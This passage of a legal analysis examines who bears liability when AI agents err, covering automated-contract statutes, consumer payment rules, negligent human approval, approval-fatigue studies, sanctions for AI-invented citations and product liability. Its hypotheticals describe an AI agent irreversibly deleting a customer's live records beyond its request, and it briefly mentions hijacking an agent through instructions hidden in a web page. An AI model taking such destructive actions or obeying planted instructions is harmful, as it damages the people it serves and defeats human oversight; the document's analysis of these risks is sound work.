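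The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also applies in New York. It bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Other law determines whether the action is attributable to that person.

These statutes avoid a difficulty with apparent authority, which requires the outsider to believe that the agent has authority. If the supplier's own software accepted the pump order in two seconds, nobody at the supplier believed anything about that order. The supplier could rely on what its staff generally believed about the distributor's account, but under section 14 it would not need to.

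However, they do not make every automated order final. Under section 10 of UETA, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's software, such as typing 11 instead of 1, can cancel if the software gave no chance to correct it. The individual must give prompt notice, return what they received and not have used or benefited from it. This does not help the distributor, because its mistake came from its own software. Section 10 leaves other errors to the ordinary law of mistake, under which a party that made a basic mistake can usually escape the contract if it did not take the risk of being wrong and the other side had reason to know about the mistake.

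Some lawyers doubt that this framework suits AI agents with a lot of discretion. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. For example, a user who tells an AI agent to "sort out the pumps" has not really decided to buy 4,000. But contract law generally looks at what the other side could reasonably understand. The supplier saw a precise order from a real customer, so a vague instruction it never saw should not count against it.

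### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted rules for the same problem in July 2024, in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. UNCITRAL (2025) sets out the text with a guide for legislators and judges. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

Article 7 determines whose action it was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide lists factors for identifying this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The person does not have to know about each step the system takes.

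Like the Restatement, the guide treats automated systems as tools. It also states that article 7 does not displace agency law, because a person may use a system on someone else's behalf. In Action A, the employee may be the one using the AI agent, but for the distributor. Liability also depends on rules outside article 7, and a user can still bring a claim against the system's supplier.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, lets a party disown an action that the party could not reasonably have expected, provided the other side knew, or should have known, that the party did not expect it. The guide treats article 8 as an exception to the principle that a business bears the risk of its automated system's output.

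The distributor would struggle to meet the first condition, because deployers know that AI agents make mistakes. It would have to argue that it could have expected a small error but not one that multiplied the intended amount by ten. Under American mistake law, what matters on the buyer's side is instead whether it took the risk of the error, so a deployer that knew its AI agent was fallible might still have a defence.

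The drafters also considered a rule for deciding what a party "intends" or "knows" when its software acts alone. One suggestion was to look at how the party had designed and deployed the system. They left the question to judges instead, so a judge may have to decide whether a supplier should have known about a mistake that only its software could have detected.

The model law encourages businesses to settle these matters by agreement. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. A clause requiring a named human to confirm any order above $50,000 would have prevented most of the argument over the pumps.

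### When a consumer's AI agent spends too much

A consumer whose AI agent makes a bad purchase will probably complain to the bank first. Regulation E, which implements the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits the consumer's loss from an "unauthorized" debit card payment or other electronic transfer from a consumer account. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) gives the limits as $50 if the consumer reports the transfer within two days of discovering it, and $500 if the consumer reports it later but within 60 days. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised.

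Suppose that, in the earlier example of the user who wanted ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, the AI agent spent $1,800 from the user's debit card on a plane ticket. The user never wanted the ticket, but that does not make the payment unauthorised under Regulation E.

An unauthorised transfer is one that someone other than the consumer initiates, without actual authority and without any benefit to the consumer. But if the consumer gave someone a card or login, that person's payments count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that they no longer are. The official commentary in *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205* applies this to a person, such as a family member or co-worker, who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. A parent who lends a teenager a debit card for petrol generally bears the loss if the teenager uses it to buy concert tickets.

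The consumer probably bears the $1,800, even if they argue that the exclusion for lent cards cannot apply to software because software is not a "person". The definitions published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) do limit the word to humans and organisations. But the argument also undermines the consumer's own claim, since an unauthorised transfer has to come from a person other than the consumer. If the AI agent is just a tool, the consumer probably initiated the payment through it. If the developer initiated the payment, the developer is a person, but the consumer gave the developer the card details.

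The consumer has a stronger case if a criminal takes over the AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The criminal is a person without authority, and the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the card or login by fraud or robbery. The bank could answer that the consumer willingly gave the login to the AI agent and that the criminal only misled the software. Regulation E does not clearly settle this.

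Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI purchases could greatly increase what banks have to pay. This could happen if AI agents are hijacked, or if banks cannot meet their burden of proving what a consumer allowed. If a consumer willingly connected an AI agent to an account and the agent makes an ordinary mistake, the text of Regulation E favours the bank. Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

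Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which uses agency law directly. It limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, unless the card's user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* says this wording is arguably broad enough to cover an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions. But credit-card law also lets consumers dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. A shopper who refuses delivery of the wrong television could use this rule. It would probably help the cheesecake baker less, because the airline issued exactly the ticket the AI agent ordered.

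Card companies add their own protections, including no liability for unauthorised payments and a procedure for reversing charges. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, warns that AI agents may move purchases to cheaper payment systems that lack these protections, such as those based on cryptocurrency.

Better records could settle some disputes. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which requires digital signatures linking a purchase to the consumer's stated limits and to the contents of the cart. If the signed limits were "baking supplies, up to $40", the baker could show that an $1,800 flight fell outside them. That would be strong evidence against actual authority, and it might also show that the airline should have noticed the mismatch. The exclusion in Regulation E for people who hand over their own card details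 would remain.

These payment rules determine only whether the consumer or the bank initially bears the loss. A consumer who loses against the bank can still argue that the seller had no good reason to think the purchase was authorised.

### The supplier's claim for the pumps

Regulation E does not apply to the distributor, which is a business. The distributor has no reason to resist paying for the 400 pumps it needed, so the dispute is over the $216,000 for the rest.

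The supplier would have an easier case in contract law. Under section 9 of UETA, the order was the distributor's own message, and the supplier accepted it, so the distributor would have to prove a mistake that the supplier had reason to know about. If the supplier relied on apparent authority instead, it would have to prove, with much the same evidence, that it reasonably believed the order was authorized.

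Past orders would be the most useful evidence. Suppose the AI agent had placed 30 orders for between 300 and 500 pumps, and the distributor had paid for them all. That history shows the AI agent could buy pumps, but it makes an order for 4,000 look wrong. The price is another warning, because this order was still at $60 each, and a buyer who wanted ten times as many pumps would normally ask for a discount. A careful salesperson would have called to check. If the earlier orders had ranged from 200 to 5,000, nothing would have looked unusual, and the distributor should have to pay for all 4,000.

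The employee's approval could strengthen the supplier's case if the supplier saw it before shipping. Suppose the supplier had doubts, waited, and received a message the next morning that the distributor's buyer had approved the order for 4,000. The employee's spending limit and ignorance of the quantity were good reasons to find no ratification, but they wouldn't help the distributor here unless the supplier knew about them. If the supplier had already shipped, or the approval never left the distributor's system, the approval would not strengthen the claim.

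If the supplier should have noticed the error, it cannot hold the distributor to 4,000 pumps, but it might still hold the distributor to 400. The previous Restatement of Agency, from 1958, allowed this when the authorised and actual contracts differed only in amount and the outsider promptly agreed to the smaller deal. The distributor would then owe $24,000 and have to let the supplier collect the surplus pumps, since knowingly keeping them could ratify the whole order.

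Even if a court holds the distributor to the order for all 4,000 pumps, the supplier may not collect the full $216,000 for the surplus. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the state legislation on sales of goods, a seller can generally claim the price only of goods that the buyer has accepted or that the seller cannot reasonably resell. If the distributor refuses the 3,600 extra pumps and the supplier resells them for $55 each, the supplier receives $198,000 and can claim the remaining $18,000 from the distributor, plus the costs of the resale.

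## Judging whether the approver and the deployer were careless

The customer in Action B lost its records, which cost it $900,000. It cannot use apparent authority, because it never relied on anything the AI agent said or ordered. Apart from any contract claim against the distributor, its most likely claim is negligence, which means harming someone through a lack of reasonable care.

To win a negligence claim, the customer must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have in the same circumstances, and thereby caused a loss of a kind that negligence law compensates. The customer can sue the employee who approved the deletion, the distributor, or both.

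### When an approval is careless

Judge Learned Hand gave American courts a rough test of breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Under this test, a person should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose a request to "remove unused storage" has a one in 1,000 chance of deleting a customer's live records. With $900,000 at stake, the expected loss is $900. If the employee earns $36 an hour, spending five minutes checking the list of files costs the distributor $3. Even if the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $9, so the check is still worth making. Courts seldom have such exact figures, but the test explains why an irreversible deletion deserves more attention than an order for printer paper, even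 if the two requests look alike on the screen.

The employee's approval probably did not authorise the deletion, but it could still have been careless. A reasonable person might have asked what the AI agent was about to delete before saying yes.

The customer must also show that a careful approver would have prevented the loss. This is easy to show if the employee could have opened a list with the customer's name on it. If the list contained only codes, the customer must persuade the court that a careful employee would have refused or asked a colleague. If the software would have deleted the records whatever the employee clicked, the approval did not cause the loss.

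### Why it matters that a person clicked

An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a tort. Under current law, software cannot commit a tort because only a person can owe a duty of care, although some proposed laws would treat an AI agent's conduct as if it were a tort. If an AI agent deletes a customer's records and no employee did anything wrong, the customer must currently prove that the deployer itself was careless or broke a contract. If an employee carelessly approved the deletion, the customer can win by proving that employee's carelessness, even if the managers did everything right.

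A deployer that adds a human approver therefore also adds a ground on which it could be found liable, but that is a poor reason to remove the approver. A deployer that let software delete customers' records without any check would have to show that this choice was reasonable, and more records would probably be wrongly deleted.

Under section 7.07 of the Restatement of Agency, employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or follow a course of conduct that the employer controls. Approving requests is assigned work, so it stays within the scope of employment even if the employee does it badly or skips a step company policy requires. An employee who used the distributor's AI agent to erase a former partner's holiday photographs would be acting outside that scope, because the deletion would serve none of the distributor's purposes.

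Some deployers may send their approvals to an outside firm. A business is generally not vicariously liable for the torts of an independent contractor, with exceptions for duties it cannot legally delegate. To decide whether a worker is a contractor or an employee, courts look mainly at how much control the business has over the work. Reviewers who use the deployer's screens, follow its detailed instructions and work at a pace it sets may count as its employees, whatever their contract calls them. A consumer who carelessly approves an AI agent's action has no employer to share the liability.

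Employees remain personally liable for their own torts, but section 7.02 protects them from outsiders' claims if they broke only a duty owed to their employer. The distributor may discipline an employee who ignored its review procedure, but the customer cannot sue the employee for that alone and must show that the employee owed it a separate duty of care. Claimants usually pursue the employer, which has more money and is more likely to have insurance.

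### Carelessness in setting up the review

The distributor can also be liable for its own mistakes. Section 7.05 covers a principal that negligently selects, trains, supervises or otherwise controls a legal agent. For an approval system, the court could look at who reviews the requests, how many they receive, what the screen shows them and what happens when they refuse one.

Law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) offer a good standard in *Humans in the Loop*. They write that a human reviewer may legitimately bear responsibility if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. In Action B, the employee needed the power to stop the deletion, a way to see which files it covered, enough knowledge to recognise a customer's records and enough time to look. If any of these was missing, the distributor's approval step was not much of a check.

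Crootof and colleagues take their advice partly from safety engineering. Since the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, some applicants to build American reactors have had to design control rooms around research on how people work. Makers of some medical devices must test whether the intended users can operate them properly. A deployer could run a similar test by planting harmful requests among the real ones and counting how many its staff approve. If they approved most of them, the deployer would have to change something, because it could no longer claim to believe the review worked.

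The professors also warn against giving reviewers conflicting goals. A manager might tell staff to examine every deletion but judge them on how many requests they clear per hour. An employee who then rushes a deletion has made a mistake that the manager encouraged.

### The limit on purely financial loss

American courts generally reject negligence claims for financial loss unless the loss results from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Without this limit, one mistake could bring claims from everyone whose business it affected. There are exceptions, including some for careless professional advice and false statements. The pump supplier in Action A would have difficulty suing in negligence for its lost profit, so its claim belongs mainly in contract.

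The law is unsettled on whether deleted data counts as damaged property, and insurance cases conflict. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that a company whose computers lost their programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting policy wording, so neither decision settles the question for negligence claims.

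Suppose the customer in Action B spent $100,000 recreating its records and lost $800,000 of business in the meantime. If the records are property, the customer can try to recover both sums as losses caused by the damage to them. If they are not, the whole $900,000 may be purely financial loss. The employee would then probably owe the customer no duty of care, and without a tort by the employee there would be no vicarious liability. The customer would have to rely on its contract with the distributor, which may cap what the distributor owes. Many courts also stop parties to a contract from suing in negligence to get around such a cap.

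### How people approve requests in practice

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. About 70% came from GitHub, where programmers report faults. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work. Problems with user review contributed to 105 cases. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, which some call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval request did not explain what the action would do. Some cases involved both problems.

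These figures do not measure how often approvals go wrong, because people post about lost files and rarely about approvals that caused no trouble, but they do separate two kinds of failure. In the first, the user turns on automatic approval and so chooses not to review requests. In the second, the user reads a request to run a routine-looking setup script but learns very little, because the script's contents aren't visible. The second failure is mostly the fault of whoever designed the request. Even the first may not be entirely the user's fault, since Zhong and colleagues say the alternative can be answering hundreds of requests in a session.

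Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

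The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true figures are probably worse. But 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This would help the customer in Action B, because it suggests that even busy professionals expect to take more care over a deletion. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests among users of the coding tool Claude Code. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable to approve.

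An experiment can show more directly whether people approve actions they should reject. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The 34 people who had to decide on every action spent an average of just under eight seconds on each decision. They approved 96 of the 238 excess actions, or 40.3%, and twelve of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

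Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, because each person had only 18 decisions to make and the requests were in plain language. But nothing real was at stake, and some of the excess actions were harmless. For example, 30 of the 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

Letting people set rules in advance did not solve the problem. Another 35 participants chose rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excess actions that came back to them for approval. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. Participants in every group said they felt highly in control, so an approver's confidence is poor evidence that the review worked.

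Experts also follow wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Among very experienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

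Other experiments found much lower rates of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, found a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though there may have been too few to detect an increase. It did seem to make them more severe. AI assistance still improved the participants' performance overall.

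These results are too far apart for an expert witness to give a court one figure for how often people approve mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. A deployer controls much of this, so its own records of how its staff approve requests would be better evidence than any of these experiments.

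### Whether the evidence excuses anyone

The employee could use these studies to argue that almost anyone would have clicked yes. That defence is weak by itself, because common practice is only evidence of what is reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboat owners lost barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried such radios, but Judge Hand's court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to take a sensible precaution.

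The employee's workload still matters. Handling 180 requests a day leaves two minutes and forty seconds for each, with no time for anything else. If a proper check of a deletion takes ten minutes, checking every request that way would take 30 hours. It would be unfair to blame the employee for not doing that, but it might be fair to blame them for never telling a manager that the job was impossible, or for giving a deletion no more thought than a stationery order.

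The same studies are more damaging to the distributor, which decided how many requests to send and what information to include in them. Now that researchers have published evidence of people approving harmful requests, a deployer can hardly call such a mistake unforeseeable. The distributor may also have been able to prevent one easily by separating the dangerous requests from the routine ones. If only ten of the 180 daily requests involved deletions or large payments, the employee could spend ten minutes on each of those and still have more than two minutes for each of the other 170.

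A well-run deployer can use this kind of evidence in its defence. If its staff caught 95 of the last 100 harmful requests it planted, it has a strong argument that it took reasonable care, even though a real one later got through. That argument would not protect it from vicarious liability if the employee who missed the real one had been careless.

### Lawyers who sign invented citations

Courts have punished many professionals for signing work that AI got wrong. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who present a filing to a federal court certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting filing without reading the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. A federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty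 on the two lawyers and their firm.

Judge Robinson, another federal judge, later dealt with a team in which only one lawyer, Seth, had used ChatGPT, without the others knowing. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* quotes the judge as holding that everyone who signed had a "nondelegable duty" to make a reasonable inquiry first. Seth explained that two close relatives had been in hospital when he was drafting and had died soon afterwards, but the judge still found that the filings broke the rules. Supreme Today's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11 Sanctions for Generative AI Misuse* reports that the judge found violations by all five lawyers who had signed.

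Firms can be liable too. On 23 June 2026, a New York appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $8,000 over invented citations and quotations, and the lawyer's firm to pay another $2,500, according to Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026). But using the firm's own software does not protect the lawyer. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* describes how a federal judge sanctioned a Morgan & Morgan lawyer in 2025 after motions cited eight cases that the firm's in-house AI platform had made up. The episode "troubled" a judge in another court when the lawyer later asked to appear there.

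The Fifth Circuit (2026) has said existing rules are enough to deter this misconduct without a special rule for AI. Courts differ more over the punishment. *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) contrasts the Sixth Circuit, which imposed serious consequences, with the Seventh, which only admonished a lawyer whose errors were limited and had not harmed the other side. In the Sixth Circuit case, the court made two lawyers jointly liable for their opponents' legal fees of $26,315.09, according to Mondaq's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six Figure Sanctions*.

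These rulings would help the customer in Action B argue that trusting AI output does not excuse the person who signed it off. But the lawyers had broken a duty to the court, so the judges did not have to decide whether the lawyers owed anyone damages for negligence. Lawyers also usually have everything that Crootof and colleagues think a reviewer needs. They can refuse to sign, they know how to look up a case, and they can find out in a few minutes whether it exists. An employee with 180 requests and a three-word description is in a much weaker position.

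### The Cigna litigation

A lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna alleges that its doctors used a system called PxDx to reject claims in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna uses PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. The plaintiffs say the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours.

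The plaintiffs' health plans said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they approved each denial. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that letting an algorithm decide, as long as a medical director "pushes the button", conflicted with the plain language of the plan. California law also requires a qualified health professional to make such denials. The judge wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

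The judge had to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and Cigna disputes them. Cigna says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says PxDx speeds up the approval of covered treatment and sends doubtful claims to doctors, who look at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before signing off. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

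The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves but let some plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties under federal benefits law and had broken California's unfair competition law. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the parties agreed in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the plaintiffs would ask by 29 October for permission to represent a larger class of patients, and that written arguments on that request would end in March 2027. When they agreed, Cigna had already produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

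The plaintiffs say that Cigna promised its members a doctor's decision and did not provide one. Their claims do not depend on negligence, and the doctors are not defendants. In the lawyers' cases, the people who signed had promised the court that they had checked. In both settings, a judge refused to accept a human signature alone as proof that someone had reviewed the work, and the consequences fell on whoever had promised the review.

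For AI agents, this makes the deployer's promises important. If the distributor's contract says that "a trained member of staff reviews every deletion", the customer can argue that a hurried click on three words broke the contract, and may not have to prove that the employee was careless.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher M.C. Elish thinks that the wrong person tends to get blamed when an automated system fails. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where poorly designed controls and displays contributed to the operators' mistakes.

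Crootof and colleagues add that the people who designed, bought or deployed a system may have been better placed to prevent the accident. They report that American judges regularly attribute liability for accidents involving robots to the human in the loop. An approval button could make this easier because it creates a record of who clicked and when, while there may be no such record of who decided to send that employee 180 requests a day.

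The reply to Elish is that a signature is useless if the signer is not responsible for it. If approvers could escape liability by proving they had not read a request, they would be safer not reading it. The lawyers' cases show why a court might reject this defense. Judges cannot check every citation in every brief, so they need someone to be responsible for them. Accountability may also make people check more carefully, though the experiments described above did not test this.

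Crootof and colleagues' four conditions offer a sensible way to choose between these views. Someone who approved a harmful action should answer for it if they had the power, information, judgment and time to stop it, but if they lacked these, they should not take the blame for the people who designed the process.

Elish's concern is weaker for employees in one respect, because vicarious liability makes the employer pay for their carelessness, so a deployer gains little in court by proving that its own employee was at fault. But the employee may still lose their job or professional licence, and a consumer who approved the action has no employer to pay. The developer may also benefit if everyone focuses on the person who clicked instead of examining the software that wrote the request.

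### Who was careless in Action B

The employee was probably careless, though not seriously so. The AI agent asked to delete files without identifying them, and the employee could easily have asked which ones it meant. The employee took two minutes and forty seconds, more than 130 times as long as the Cigna doctors allegedly spent on each claim. The employee's case would be much stronger if the screen offered only "yes" and "no", nobody was available to answer questions, and managers complained whenever a refusal held up work.

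The distributor's conduct looks worse. It gave the AI agent access to a customer's live records and let a three-word approval lead to a deletion that nobody could undo. It also put that request in a queue with 179 others. It might defend any one of these choices, but together they made a serious mistake likely. A delay before permanent deletion, or a second approval for anything that belonged to a customer, would have cost very little compared with $900,000.

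The customer should therefore claim on both grounds, because the distributor will find it hard to answer one without strengthening the other. If the distributor argues that nobody could have reviewed 180 requests properly, it defends the employee but criticises its own system. If it argues that the system gave the employee everything needed to spot the problem, it helps prove that the employee was careless, and it is vicariously liable for that carelessness.

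The distributor's best defense is to show that a careful employee using a well-designed review would also have missed the mistake. For example, the AI agent might have shown the employee a list of old test files and then deleted the customer's records. The employee would have had no reason to refuse, and the customer would have to look for fault in the access the distributor gave the agent or in the software.

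## Testing a claim against the developer

The customer in Action B may recover little from the distributor, which could be insolvent or have a contract that caps what it owes. The customer could then sue the software company, whose AI agent proposed "remove unused storage" and deleted the records. The customer has no contract with the software company, so the claim would have to be in tort.

### Design, warnings and negligence

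Claimants usually sue for both negligence and product liability, the law on harm from defective products. Product liability law differs from state to state, but many courts start from the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on the subject.

Under section 2, a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The claimant generally has to identify the alternative and show that it was practical. A court then weighs the harm the alternative would have prevented against its disadvantages, including expense and any loss of usefulness. For example, requiring an AI agent to ask for confirmation of every keystroke might make it very safe, but would also make it impractical to use.

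Some states also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who blame ChatGPT for a death, rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test is less useful in Action B, because ordinary people have few settled expectations about how business software should manage storage.

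A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk. But a warning does not excuse a dangerous design if the developer could reasonably have removed the danger. For example, a warning in the manual that deletions are permanent would not defeat a claim that the software should have kept a recoverable copy.

A negligence claim concerns the developer's conduct, such as how it tested the AI agent and responded to complaints. The evidence is often the same as for a design defect claim, but negligence does not require the software to be a "product".

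The limit on purely financial loss applies to all these claims, so the customer still needs its records to count as property. The limit also rules out most tort claims over Action A, because buying 3,600 unwanted pumps damages no property. The distributor's claim against the software company is therefore mainly in contract.

### Whether an AI agent is a product

The 1998 Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible property, and courts have often treated software as a service. The Ninth Circuit drew a more useful distinction, between ideas and technical tools, in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had become seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and the court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software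 that fails to do its job might be treated like the charts.

The most important ruling on AI so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide. She blamed the design of Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company argued its app was software and not a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected that argument and let the design claim continue.

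Under the ruling, the app counts as a product only to the extent that the alleged defect comes from its design, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025). McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write that the judge looked at the kind of harm the mother alleged, which came from design choices. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) places the decision in a line of cases, beginning with social media, in which courts examine what a feature does instead of asking whether all software is a product.

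Other judges have been more cautious. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court in *K.G.M. v. Meta* would not extend product liability to social media. In March 2026 the California jury in that case still found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, which shows why a careful claimant pleads negligence as well.

More rulings on AI should follow. A February order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI. The claims include strict liability, negligence and failure to warn, according to National Law Review. Google, facing similar claims over a man's suicide, argued in May that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

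Google's argument is less persuasive for an AI agent's actions than for a chatbot's words, because a command that deletes a customer's records doesn't contain ideas the way a conversation or the mushroom guide does. The software in Action B is much more like the aeronautical chart. A court that accepts the reasoning in *Garcia* should have little trouble treating the software's approval screen and deletion controls as parts of a product. However, these are all trial-court decisions, and judges in another state could disagree.

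### When the approval step is the defect

The approval request may itself be the defect. In Action B, the software company's screen showed three words and no file names. A reasonable alternative would have listed the files and their owners and warned that the deletion was permanent. This would have taken little extra work, because the software had to identify the files before it could delete them.

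The developer has a stronger defense when the effect of a command is hard to predict. A setup script may download another program that does something else, and no summary could reliably describe all of that in advance. The claimant would then need to propose a different alternative, such as running the script first on a copy of the system. The court would have to decide whether the extra safety justified the time and computing power this takes.

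A second possible defect is the lack of a safeguard before an irreversible action. Suppose the software company has 2,000 deployers, and keeping deleted files for 48 hours would cost it $100 a year for each, or $200,000 a year in total. If the delay prevented one loss like Action B every two years, it would save an average of $450,000 a year, more than twice its cost.

The customer could also point to other companies' software. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, already applied a 48-hour delay to deletions made on its website, which is good evidence that such a safeguard was practical. Railway later extended the delay to deletions made by software, but this would be less useful against Railway itself, because Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a claimant from using a company's own later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective. The claimant may use it to show that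 the improvement was feasible if the company denies this.

The right defendant depends on who was responsible for the missing safeguard. In the PocketOS incident, for example, different companies supplied the model, the AI agent and the system that carried out the deletion. Under section 5 of the product liability Restatement, the supplier of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A company that supplied only the model could therefore argue that another company designed the approval screen.

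If an AI agent comes with automatic approval switched on, the developer chose to remove human review, and the claimant can propose a design that leaves it off by default. If the user switched it on after a clear warning, the developer has a much better defence, though a weaker one if the only other setting would have interrupted the user hundreds of times in a session.

A claimant should be careful about proposing more approval requests as the alternative design, because the alternative must be one that would have reduced the harm. The developer could cite Yan's experiment, in which people who had to decide on every action still approved many that went beyond the user's request. A better proposal would let the AI agent do reversible work without asking and require a separate, detailed confirmation only for permanent deletions and large payments.

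The same difficulty affects failure-to-warn claims, because a warning that nobody would have read could not have prevented the loss. The customer in Action B would probably fail if it complained only that the manual lacked a paragraph. It would have a better claim if it argued that the screen should have said "permanently delete all records for this customer", since even a hurried employee might have stopped at that.

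### The defence that a human approved it

The developer's main defense will be that its AI agent asked for approval and the employee gave it. The developer could argue that the approval was a superseding cause, a later event so unexpected that the law no longer holds the earlier wrongdoer responsible for the harm. If this argument succeeds, the developer pays nothing, even if its software was defective.

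Later carelessness does not usually have this effect. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had failed to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and drove into a roadworks site, injuring a worker. The contractor blamed the driver, but New York's highest court held that the contractor could still be liable, even though nobody could have foreseen the seizure. The contractor had failed to put up a proper barrier, and a car entering the site was the kind of accident a barrier should prevent.

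Developers add confirmation screens because people and software make mistakes. If a screen's design makes users likely to approve harmful actions by mistake, it creates the risk it was meant to reduce. The published research on mistaken approvals counts against the developer as well as the deployer, and the developer's own records may show how quickly users click through the screen and how often they open the details.

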